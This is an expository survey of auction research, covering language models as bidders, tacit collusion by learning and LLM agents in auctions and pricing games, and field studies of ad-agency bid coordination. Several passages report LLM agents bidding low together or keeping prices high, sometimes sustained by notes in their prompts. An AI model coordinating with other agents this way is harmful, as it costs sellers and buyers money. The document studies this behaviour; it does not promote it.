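Newer simulations still use fixed floors. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark that runs many learned bidding policies in the same auctions, includes a floor price to stop advertisers from colluding on low bids. The policies learn from past bidding records instead of by trial and error in live auctions. A floor is a sensible precaution for a platform, but it hides how far bids would have fallen without it.

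## Experiments with language models as bidders

A Q-learner learns how to bid only from the rewards it receives. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Its training text almost certainly includes explanations of Vickrey's auction, so it may bid truthfully in its first auction, before it has received any reward.

Experimenters use a language model as a bidder by sending it a prompt that describes the auction and states the model's value for the item. The model usually writes a short plan and then a bid. Its parameters stay the same throughout the experiment, so winning or losing doesn't update any stored estimate. It can adapt only if the next prompt includes its own notes or a record of earlier auctions.

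Such notes can greatly affect how well a model performs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked GPT-4 to find the most profitable price for a single seller. It succeeded in all 12 runs when it could keep its plans and insights from one period to the next, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters erased them, even though the prompt still listed past prices and profits. Their auction experiment did not include this comparison.

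### Truthful bidding without practice

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put three copies of the same model into a sealed-bid second-price auction. Each bidder drew a random value between $0 and $49. In the prompt, the researchers explained the payment rule, told the bidder that this was its only chance to bid, and instructed it to maximise its expected profit. GPT-4o played about 90 auctions and each of the other models about 30. In the table, the gap is the average distance between bid and value, as a share of the average value.

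| Model | Gap | Bids within 2% of value | Direction of the other bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 31% | 81% too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 27% | 67% too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 74% | All too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 99% | A single bid, too low |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 4% | 94% too low |

GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost truthfully. Most of the other models bid below their values, whereas people in laboratory experiments tend to bid above theirs.

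Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran almost the same auction with 150 bids per model. GPT-4o bid $3.30 below its value on average, and Gemma 3 27B, a model with openly available parameters, bid $5.30 below. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closer, at $0.50 and $1.60 below. Bids from four more capable models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed the value by 3 cents on average under the standard rules.

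Because the values were random and came from the same range, each bidder had a strict incentive to bid its value, unlike a runner-up with a fixed low value, but the incentive was weak. In the second-price auctions of Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o bid about 88 percent of its value. A bidder with a value of $24.50 and two truthful rivals earns about $2.04 an auction if it bids its value, and only about 8 cents less if it bids 12 percent below it. The seller loses more, because if all three bidders bid 88 percent of their values, the same bidder wins but pays 12 percent less.

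### Practice and explanations

GPT-4o didn't improve with practice. Shah and colleagues had it play 15 rounds. Their prompts listed its past values, bids and profits, along with everyone's bids, and told it to learn from them. The gap was 12.8 percent in the first five rounds and 14.5 percent in the last five, a difference that could easily be chance. But 15 rounds is a very short test. A bidder with a value of $24.50 who bids 12 percent too low loses an auction worth winning only about once in 18 rounds. Feng and colleagues' learners had millions of auctions to learn from such losses.

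Explaining the rule worked better, at least for the older models. Zhu and colleagues kept the auction the same and changed the text that came with it. The table gives the average error in dollars across four older models.

| Change to the prompt | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the bid wins and if it loses | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| Explains that the bid decides whether one wins, not what one pays | 3.20 | 1.95 |
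| Asks for the worst case of each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Describes the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids | 3.20 | 3.55 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| Tells the model to be risk-averse | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The two explanations in the top rows gave the bidder the reason truthful bidding is safe. Asking it to think about its rivals, whose behaviour is irrelevant to the best bid, made matters worse because the models bid even less. The two improvements were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but fell just short of significance after a correction for all twenty changes that Zhu and colleagues tried.

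The models' written plans did not reliably show whether an explanation had worked. None of the 600 plans written after the explanation in the second row repeated its point, although the bids improved.

Changing the auction format helped more than most explanations did. Gemma's average bid rose from $5.30 below value to $0.30 below in an ascending clock auction, where the price rises in steps and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o's gap fell from 10.7 percent to less than 1 percent in a similar comparison.

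They also kept the sealed bid but described it as the price at which the bidder would leave such a clock. This roughly halved GPT-4o's gap, from 11.8 to 6.2 percent, and slightly lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's. But it raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 5.0 to 9.3 percent, so a description that reduces one model's gap may increase another's.

### Recalled or learned

A language model that bids truthfully in a one-off auction must be relying on its training, on reasoning about the rules in the prompt, or on both, because it has had no feedback from that auction to learn from.

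Prior knowledge can also explain the errors. The most common plan among the older models was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when the winner pays its own bid. Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's plans under three rules, where the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. It planned to bid below value in 66, 68 and 60 percent of cases, and its bids averaged between 82 and 88 percent of value under all three. In equilibrium, bidders bid below value under the first rule, at value under the second, and above value under the third. GPT-4o seems to have applied the same general idea about auctions under all three rules.

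Newer models more often wrote out a proof that truthful bidding is best, but they could also derive the wrong strategy. Under the standard description, Claude Sonnet 5 bid exactly its value. When the prompt instead described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, its average error rose to $8.70. The auction hadn't changed, but in many of its plans the model now derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, where each of three bidders bids two thirds of their value. Following that formula would produce an average error of about $8.20, a third of the average value, so most of its bids probably did follow it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid truthfully.

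A bidder that had learned from its profits would have had no reason to change its bid when the wording changed. GPT-5's consistency is harder to interpret, because it may have worked out the best bid from the payment rule each time or recognised a familiar auction under both descriptions.

GPT-5-mini's behaviour in the clock auctions of Shah and colleagues also looks like recall. It output the dominant strategy immediately and never completed the price-by-price procedure, so the experimenters recorded no bids. It was much less accurate in common-value auctions, where the item has the same value for everyone but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of it. Its bids there deviated by an average of 15 percent under the second-price rule and 30 percent under the first-price rule, though the scale differs from the one used for private values. Common-value auctions are harder to reason about, so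 these errors don't prove that its other bids came from memory.

A seller may benefit more from bidders that already know truthful bidding is optimal than from bidders that learn it by trial and error. A runner-up that knows the textbook answer might bid its value even after losing a thousand auctions in a row, while a Q-learner's losses give it no reason to do so. Neither study tests this, because both draw values at random instead of always giving the same bidder the highest value. Textbooks also explain that losing bidders pay nothing and how bidding rings work, so prior knowledge could just as well help models coordinate.

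### Low bids in a first-price auction

Fish and colleagues tested whether language models bid low together in the setting that Banchio and Skrzypacz had used for Q-learners. Two GPT-4 bidders with the same constant value $v$ competed in 300 first-price auctions without being able to send each other messages. Each prompt included the model's own notes and its results from the last 100 auctions, including the lowest bid that would have won each one.

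Fish and colleagues used two versions of the prompt. Both told the bidder to put long-run profit first and to explore many strategies. One added that lower bids lead to lower payments, and so to higher profits when the bidder wins, and the other added that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true of a first-price auction. They ran each version four times for each of three values, for a total of 24 runs.

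With the reminder about payments, each bidder earned $0.115v$ per auction on average, often by bidding well below its value. With the reminder about winning, each earned only $0.006v$. Because both bidders had the same value and one of them always won, the seller received about $0.77v$ in the first case and $0.99v$ in the second. The seller's revenue was therefore more than a fifth lower with the reminder about payments than with the one about winning, although the payment reminder was a single sentence that mentioned neither the rival nor cooperation.

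GPT-4 bid low under one of the prompts even though it had the same feedback that made Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners bid competitively.

It is less clear that the bidders were coordinating. A model that has just read that lower bids are more profitable may bid low for that reason alone, and 300 auctions may not be enough to correct it. Fish and colleagues didn't test how the bidders would respond if one of them suddenly bid more. They also didn't try a prompt with neither reminder, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 would bid without them. We can't assume the result carries over to a second-price auction, where a lower winning bid doesn't mean a lower payment.

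### Messages between sellers

The clearest test of communication is in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), where the sellers might collude. In a continuous double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asks, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an ask. In this experiment, GPT-4.1 played five buyers, who valued a lot of metal at $100, and five sellers, who valued it at $80. Each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, at the midpoint between the matched bid and ask. The competitive price was $90.

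In ten sessions, every seller could send the others one message per round, and in another ten, they could not send messages. The prompt never suggested collusion. In further sessions with messages, the sellers also received a warning that a regulator was monitoring them, a demand from their chief executive for healthy profit margins, or both.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
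|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, monitoring | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

With messages, the sellers asked for more and their asks became more alike over time. But the difference in trade prices is uncertain, since the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, and the sellers didn't earn more. The averages imply roughly 40 trades per session with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers apparently agreed on asks that the buyers often refused to pay.

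Pressure for profit moved prices far more than messages did, and the monitoring made almost no difference once the pressure was there. Sellers may have produced this effect without colluding, although it resembles strong collusion. The chief executive's message also said that management tracked the average price of each seller's trades and would decommission sellers with poor margins, which gave each seller a reason to hold out for a high price on every trade. The drop in total profit fits this explanation.

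A double auction of this kind is not truthful, because a seller's ask affects the price it receives. Even a self-interested seller acting alone has a reason to ask for more than $80, so only the increase that comes with messages is evidence of coordination.

*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) compares coordinating bidders with independent ones. For three of four small models, coordination reduced the seller's revenue by about 11 to 12 credits and made bids near the item's base price much more common. Revenue hardly changed for the fourth.

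The bidders in Fish and colleagues' experiment and the sellers in the double auction were all told to maximise their own profit, so neither experiment shows what language models would do with a shared objective like the two refineries' joint reward.

### What pricing games add

Some questions about coordination, such as whether more capable models stop coordinating, have been answered only in pricing games, where sellers repeatedly set prices for competing products. When Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, two sellers that could not communicate still earned a profit almost halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

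Fish and colleagues also have better evidence here of why prices stay high. They reset a pricing run to an earlier point and replaced the model's notes with notes from other runs that advised against starting a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. Notes in the prompt can sustain high prices much as a Q-learner's memory of past prices does, and can do so within a few hundred periods. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, similarly find that models tend to maintain or restore high prices when their prompt contains a more collusive history.

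The choice of model matters too. In the double auctions, the differences were within the margin of error. GPT-4.1 sellers traded at $91.44 on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63, with a mixed group in between. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found much larger differences in a pricing game with four sellers and no messages. Sellers that all used the same small Claude model captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make. The figure was 72 percent for Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek, while GPT sellers captured none of it because they priced above the monopoly level. Mixing the models did not by itself bring prices down.

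These results are weak evidence about second-price auctions, because the incentives differ. A seller that keeps its price high in a pricing game gives up customers it could win by undercutting, whereas a bidder that would lose a second-price auction anyway loses nothing by bidding low. Language models might therefore sustain low bids more easily than high prices, and it would be harder to tell whether they were coordinating.

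## Evidence from advertising auctions in use

In simulations and laboratory experiments, researchers set the bidders' values, so they can measure how far each bid is from the bidder's value. An advertising platform records bids, prices and winners, but not what a click is worth to the advertiser. A bid of $0.60 may come from an advertiser who values a click at $0.60, or from one who values it at $1 and underbids by 40 percent. Even a platform that runs the bidding programs has only the values their owners enter, and Kolumbus and Nisan showed that owners can gain by entering false ones.

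Much of the field evidence also comes from GSP auctions, in which an advertiser often does best by bidding below its value.

### Inferring values from low regret

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, work around the missing values by assuming that advertisers have low regret. They look for the values at which no fixed bid would have earned an advertiser much more than the bids it actually placed. A value $v$ fits the data with an error of $\epsilon$ if, for every alternative bid $b'$,

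$$v\,\Delta P(b')\le\Delta C(b')+\epsilon,$$

where $\Delta P$ is the change in clicks from switching to $b'$ and $\Delta C$ is the change in cost.

Suppose an advertiser's bids brought it 100 clicks for $60 in a week. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $84, and a lower one 80 clicks for $42. The 20 extra clicks would have cost $1.20 each, so if the advertiser has no regret, it values a click at $1.20 or less. The lower bid would have saved $0.90 per click lost, so it also values a click at $0.90 or more. If the researcher allows $2 of regret over the week, the range widens to $0.80–$1.30. If the advertiser bid $0.70 all week, it was underbidding at any value in that range.

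Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to nine Bing accounts from one industry over one week. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, up to several times an hour, because programs probably managed those accounts. For each ad, they inferred the value that brought the advertiser's profit closest, in proportion, to what the best fixed bid would have earned. Bids averaged about 60 percent of the inferred values.

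For about 30 percent of the ads in an account, the bids did about as well as the best fixed bid, or better. For the rest, the shortfall in profit ranged fairly evenly from 0 to 40 percent, which Nekipelov and colleagues interpret as a sign that the programs were still learning. Ads with a larger shortfall also tended to underbid slightly more. But these were GSP auctions, which are not truthful, so bids at 60 percent of value do not by themselves indicate coordination or poor learning.

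The method usually identifies a single value for each bidder. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applies it to 120 bidders, testing every whole-number value from 1 to 60, and finds a single best fit for all but one. This estimate can still be wrong if the bidder had high regret.

#### Why the method can't test truthfulness

In a second-price auction, assuming low regret largely amounts to assuming that bidders bid their values. Suppose a program always bids 0.6 and its rivals' bids are spread across all levels. The program would have no regret if its value were 0.6, so the method infers that value and classifies the program as truthful, even if its true value is 1 and it has failed to learn.

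The runner-up's value is even harder to infer. If the favourite never bids below 0.6, any value from 0 to 0.6 is consistent with the runner-up always losing. Bids averaging 0.25 could then be truthful or only half the runner-up's value, and we can't tell which from the auction records.

The estimate also depends on what advertisers want. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) finds strong evidence in Bing data that they value having their ads seen as well as clicked. Suppose an advertiser values a click at $1 and a view at $0.02, and one view in 20 leads to a click. Each click then comes with an average of 20 views, worth $0.40 in total, so the advertiser's truthful bid in a second-price auction with payment per click is $1.40. A researcher who counted only the value of the click would conclude that the advertiser was overbidding.

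### A second-price auction in an app store

*Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2026) studies second-price auctions at a leading Android app store in a large Asian country. When a user searches for a keyword, the store sells a single ad slot above the results. The main sample covers 1,800 keywords and 5.18 million auctions in one week, and it includes the losing bids, which auction data often lack.

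The store multiplies each bid by its estimate of how likely the user is to install the app, and the app with the highest product wins. The winner pays only if the user installs the app, and the price is the lowest bid that would still have won. For example, an app that bids 5 with an estimated install rate of 2 percent beats one that bids 6 with a rate of 1 percent, and pays 3 per install.

In this study, the store runs the learning algorithm. It estimates install rates by Thompson sampling, so its estimates vary at random from auction to auction. Rashid and colleagues assume that advertisers maximise their profit in each auction separately. Truthful bidding is then weakly dominant, so they take an advertiser's average bid as its value. If an advertiser values an install at 10 but always bids 5, they record its value as 5. The results therefore can't show whether advertisers bid truthfully.

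#### Whether advertisers look ahead

The study does test whether advertisers sacrifice profit now to pay less later. The store starts every new ad with an average estimated install rate of 10 percent, although the median new ad's true rate is 0.13 percent. This inflated estimate often raises the price for an established advertiser. That advertiser could lower its bid for a while and let the new ad win. After 90 views without an install, the new ad's estimate would fall to 1 percent, and the established advertiser could win again at a lower price.

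Rashid and colleagues find no sign of this. When an established advertiser's cost per install rose by 1, its average bid in the next hour changed by about 0.001. Using only cost changes linked to new ads, they estimate a change of 0.002, with a standard error of 0.013. In a separate model of bidding over time, 93.6 percent of the estimates of the weight that established advertisers place on future profit were zero.

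This is good evidence against coordination that depends on patience, such as bid rotation, at least in this market. It is weaker evidence about learning programs, because an advertiser who chose a bid once and forgot about it would also ignore changes in its costs, and in about 38 percent of cases an advertiser's bid for a keyword stayed the same all week. Patience may also bring little benefit here, because a strong new bidder arrives about once every 70 auctions. An advertiser that drove down one rival's score would soon face another rival.

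The store's random draws may also encourage truthful bidding. Like the staircase auction of Aggarwal and colleagues, they sometimes let a lower-ranked ad win, which gives an advertiser that usually loses some reason to care about its bid. The median keyword had 37 bidders during the week, and the median number of different ads shown was 32. Few bidders were therefore runners-up that never won, though many may have won only because stronger rivals were absent.

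A high price in these auctions isn't evidence that losing bidders are truthful either, because the price also depends on the store's estimates. Using the inferred values, Rashid and colleagues calculate that starting the estimates for new ads at 10 percent instead of 0.2 percent earns the store about 32 percent more. The gain comes from new ads that finish second and raise the price the winner pays.

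### Budgets and return targets

Many bidding programs don't maximise profit. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, explain that advertisers usually hand their bidding to specialised firms because bids have to arrive within milliseconds. A firm might be tempted to spend as much of its client's money as it can, so the client sets a fixed budget for each campaign. The client doesn't expect any of the budget back and judges the firm by what it buys with the money.

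A bidder with a budget can make a mistake by bidding its value, even in a second-price auction. Suppose a program has $8 to spend on three impressions, sold one after another.

| Impression | Value | Highest rival bid | Bids its value | Bids two thirds of its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $8 | Wins, pays $8 | Loses |
| Second | $9 | $4 | Has no money left | Wins, pays $4 |
| Third | $6 | $3 | Has no money left | Wins, pays $3 |
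| Total value won | | | $10 | $15 |
| Profit | | | $2 | $8 |

The program that bids its true value spends its whole budget on the first impression. The lower bids buy more value for less money, and would also be better for a program built to maximize profit.

A return target can have the opposite effect. Suppose a program tries to win as much value as possible while getting at least $1.20 of value, on average, for each dollar it spends. One impression is worth $10 and costs $4, and another is worth $6 and costs $9. Truthful bids win only the first. If the program bids 1.6 times its values, it wins both and gets $16 of value for $13, or about $1.23 per dollar. It loses $3 on the second impression, but the first returns enough to keep the average above the target.

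Whether truthful bidding is best for a program that maximises return depends on how return is defined. Bichler and colleagues consider programs that maximise the expected value of $(v-p)/p$, where $v$ is the bidder's value and $p$ is the price. If a lost auction counts as zero, winning raises this return only when the price is below the value, so truthful bidding is still best in a second-price auction. They also consider $v/p$, which is positive after any win, so a program that maximised it without a budget would gain from winning at any price.

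These goals make low bids harder to interpret. A program with a value of $1 per click that bids $0.67 because of its budget looks just like a truthful program with a value of $0.67. Rashid and colleagues checked their main conclusions by capping each advertiser's daily spending on a keyword at the highest amount they had observed. The conclusions held, but this check doesn't show whether budgets had already lowered the bids from which the researchers inferred values.

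Budgets and return targets also make falling revenue harder to interpret. Some ad exchanges reported large losses after they switched from second-price to first-price auctions. Tacit coordination is one possible explanation, since Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners bid far lower in first-price auctions. Bichler and colleagues offer another explanation, that when competition is limited, bidders that maximise returns pay less in first-price auctions even in equilibrium. In their simulations, coordination was not robust when the Q-learners had different settings, and it did not appear when Q-learners competed with other common algorithms.

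These explanations are hard to separate using field data because exchanges switched at different times, some advertisers may have moved between exchanges, and advertising spending varies with the season and the economy.

### Agencies that bid for competing advertisers

An agency that bids for competing advertisers is the closest real-world counterpart to the simulated agency trained on its clients' combined profit. Coordinating their bids is generally legal in the US and the EU, where an independent agency may decide how to bid for its clients. However, competing advertisers may not hire a common agency to fix prices.

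#### Agency mergers and Google's revenue

In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019) estimate how concentration among ad agencies affects Google's revenue from search ads. They combine a directory linking about 6,000 large US advertisers to their agencies with data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017. Seven networks own most of the major agencies, and the four largest handled about 70 percent of the search volume.

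Decarolis and Rovigatti use 21 acquisitions of agencies by networks, because comparing advertisers before and after they hire an agency would be misleading. Advertisers' average cost per click fell from about $4 to $3 when they hired one, but they may have hired it because they had been bidding too much. A network that buys an agency with clients in hundreds of small markets, however, is unlikely to have done so because of the prices it expected in any one of them.

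The researchers first group keywords into markets by meaning and by which advertisers bid on them. In each market, they measure concentration by adding up the squares of the agencies' percentage shares. If agencies with shares of 20 and 10 percent merge, their contribution to this sum rises from 500 to 900. The researchers use this predicted rise of 400 to isolate the change in concentration that comes from the merger.

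Concentration rose by an average of 245 points in markets affected by mergers, and the estimates imply that this reduced Google's revenue by 11.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 5.5 to 17 percent). Without the merger method, the estimated drop is only about 5 percent. The revenue figures are also estimates, calculated from average prices, search volumes and click rates.

The decline came from lower prices per click, not from fewer searches or keywords. Coordinated bidding is only one way to lower prices. An agency can also keep its clients out of the same auctions by giving them different keywords, places or times of day. When the network MDC bought the agency Forsman, about two thirds of the keywords their clients shared around the time of the merger were shared only before it. When the larger network WPP bought SHIFT Communications, most of the shared keywords stayed shared.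 Networks may also have more bargaining power. The 11.3 percent decline is therefore better evidence about buyer concentration than about coordinated bidding.

It is also a short-run estimate. According to the American Economic Association's summary, the study leaves out what platforms might do to recover the lost revenue, such as offering bidding tools directly to advertisers so that they no longer need agencies.

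#### Detecting coordinated bids

In *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023) look for coordination in the bids themselves. They study GSP auctions for 71 popular keywords on a major search engine, held on 12 days in late 2010 and early 2011. For each keyword, one agency represented two bidders, and no other agency represented more than one.

They compare the bids with a particular competitive equilibrium of the GSP auction. In this equilibrium, each advertiser bids up to the point where it would be equally happy in the slot above, paying its own bid. Leaving out quality scores, the bid $b_i$ of the advertiser in slot $i$ then implies a value of

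$$\hat v_i=\frac{x_{i-1}b_i-x_ib_{i+1}}{x_{i-1}-x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the number of clicks in slot $i$. If bidding is competitive, an advertiser's implied value should be at least as high as that of the advertiser below it.

The researchers illustrate the test with the same five-bidder auction as in the agency simulations, with values from 5 down to 1 and four slots that receive 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. The agency again represents the first and third advertisers. The table shows the bid of its lower-value client.

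| Bidding | Client's bid | Value it implies | Value implied by the bid below | Difference | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 2.3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 96 |
| Mild coordination | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 86 |
| Stronger coordination | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 | −0.4 | 82 |

Under mild coordination, the client bids as if its value were only just high enough to keep its slot. One auction isn't enough to detect this, because two competing advertisers might really have the same value. But the search engine constantly updates its quality scores, and a coordinating agency has to adjust the client's bid each time to keep the difference between the two advertisers' implied values at zero. A difference that stays near zero over many auctions is therefore suspicious.

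Decarolis and colleagues calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the median difference for each keyword. The interval was entirely positive for 32 keywords, which they classify as competitive, and entirely negative for 3. It included zero for the other 36, which they classify as mild coordination. By this count, agencies coordinated bids for 55 percent of the keywords.

One weakness of the rule is that a competitive keyword with noisy data could also have an interval that includes zero. The intervals also do not account for the possibility that one auction's bids may resemble the last one's. However, classifying keywords by where the central 80 percent or so of the differences lay gave the same result. In Yahoo auctions from 2008, when agency bidding was probably uncommon, the median difference was clearly positive, at about 0.07. This supports treating positive differences as a sign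 of competition, although the bidders and the search engine were different. Using the Yahoo data as the benchmark raised the share of keywords with coordination to 70 percent.

For the 36 keywords with mild coordination, competitive bidding would have raised revenue by at most 7.9 percent on average, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 10.4 percent. This is an upper limit because the client's true value is uncertain and the estimate uses the highest value compatible with the bid. In the example, a bid of 1.8 is compatible with any value between 2 and 4, so the estimate uses 4. If the true value were 2, coordination would have cost the search engine nothing.

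Decarolis and colleagues attribute about three quarters of the loss to independent advertisers, who bid less because the agency's clients compete less. But that share matches the drop in what independent advertisers pay, which doesn't measure how much they changed their bids. In the example, mild coordination costs the search engine 10 per auction. The independent advertiser in second place pays 5 less because the agency's client below it lowered its bid. The independent advertiser then bids less too, which saves the agency's top client the other 5.

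This affects how the estimates apply to truthful auctions, because in a VCG auction an independent advertiser that maximises profit in each auction has no reason to lower its bid when an agency lowers its clients' bids. The agency could therefore reduce revenue only through its own clients' bids.
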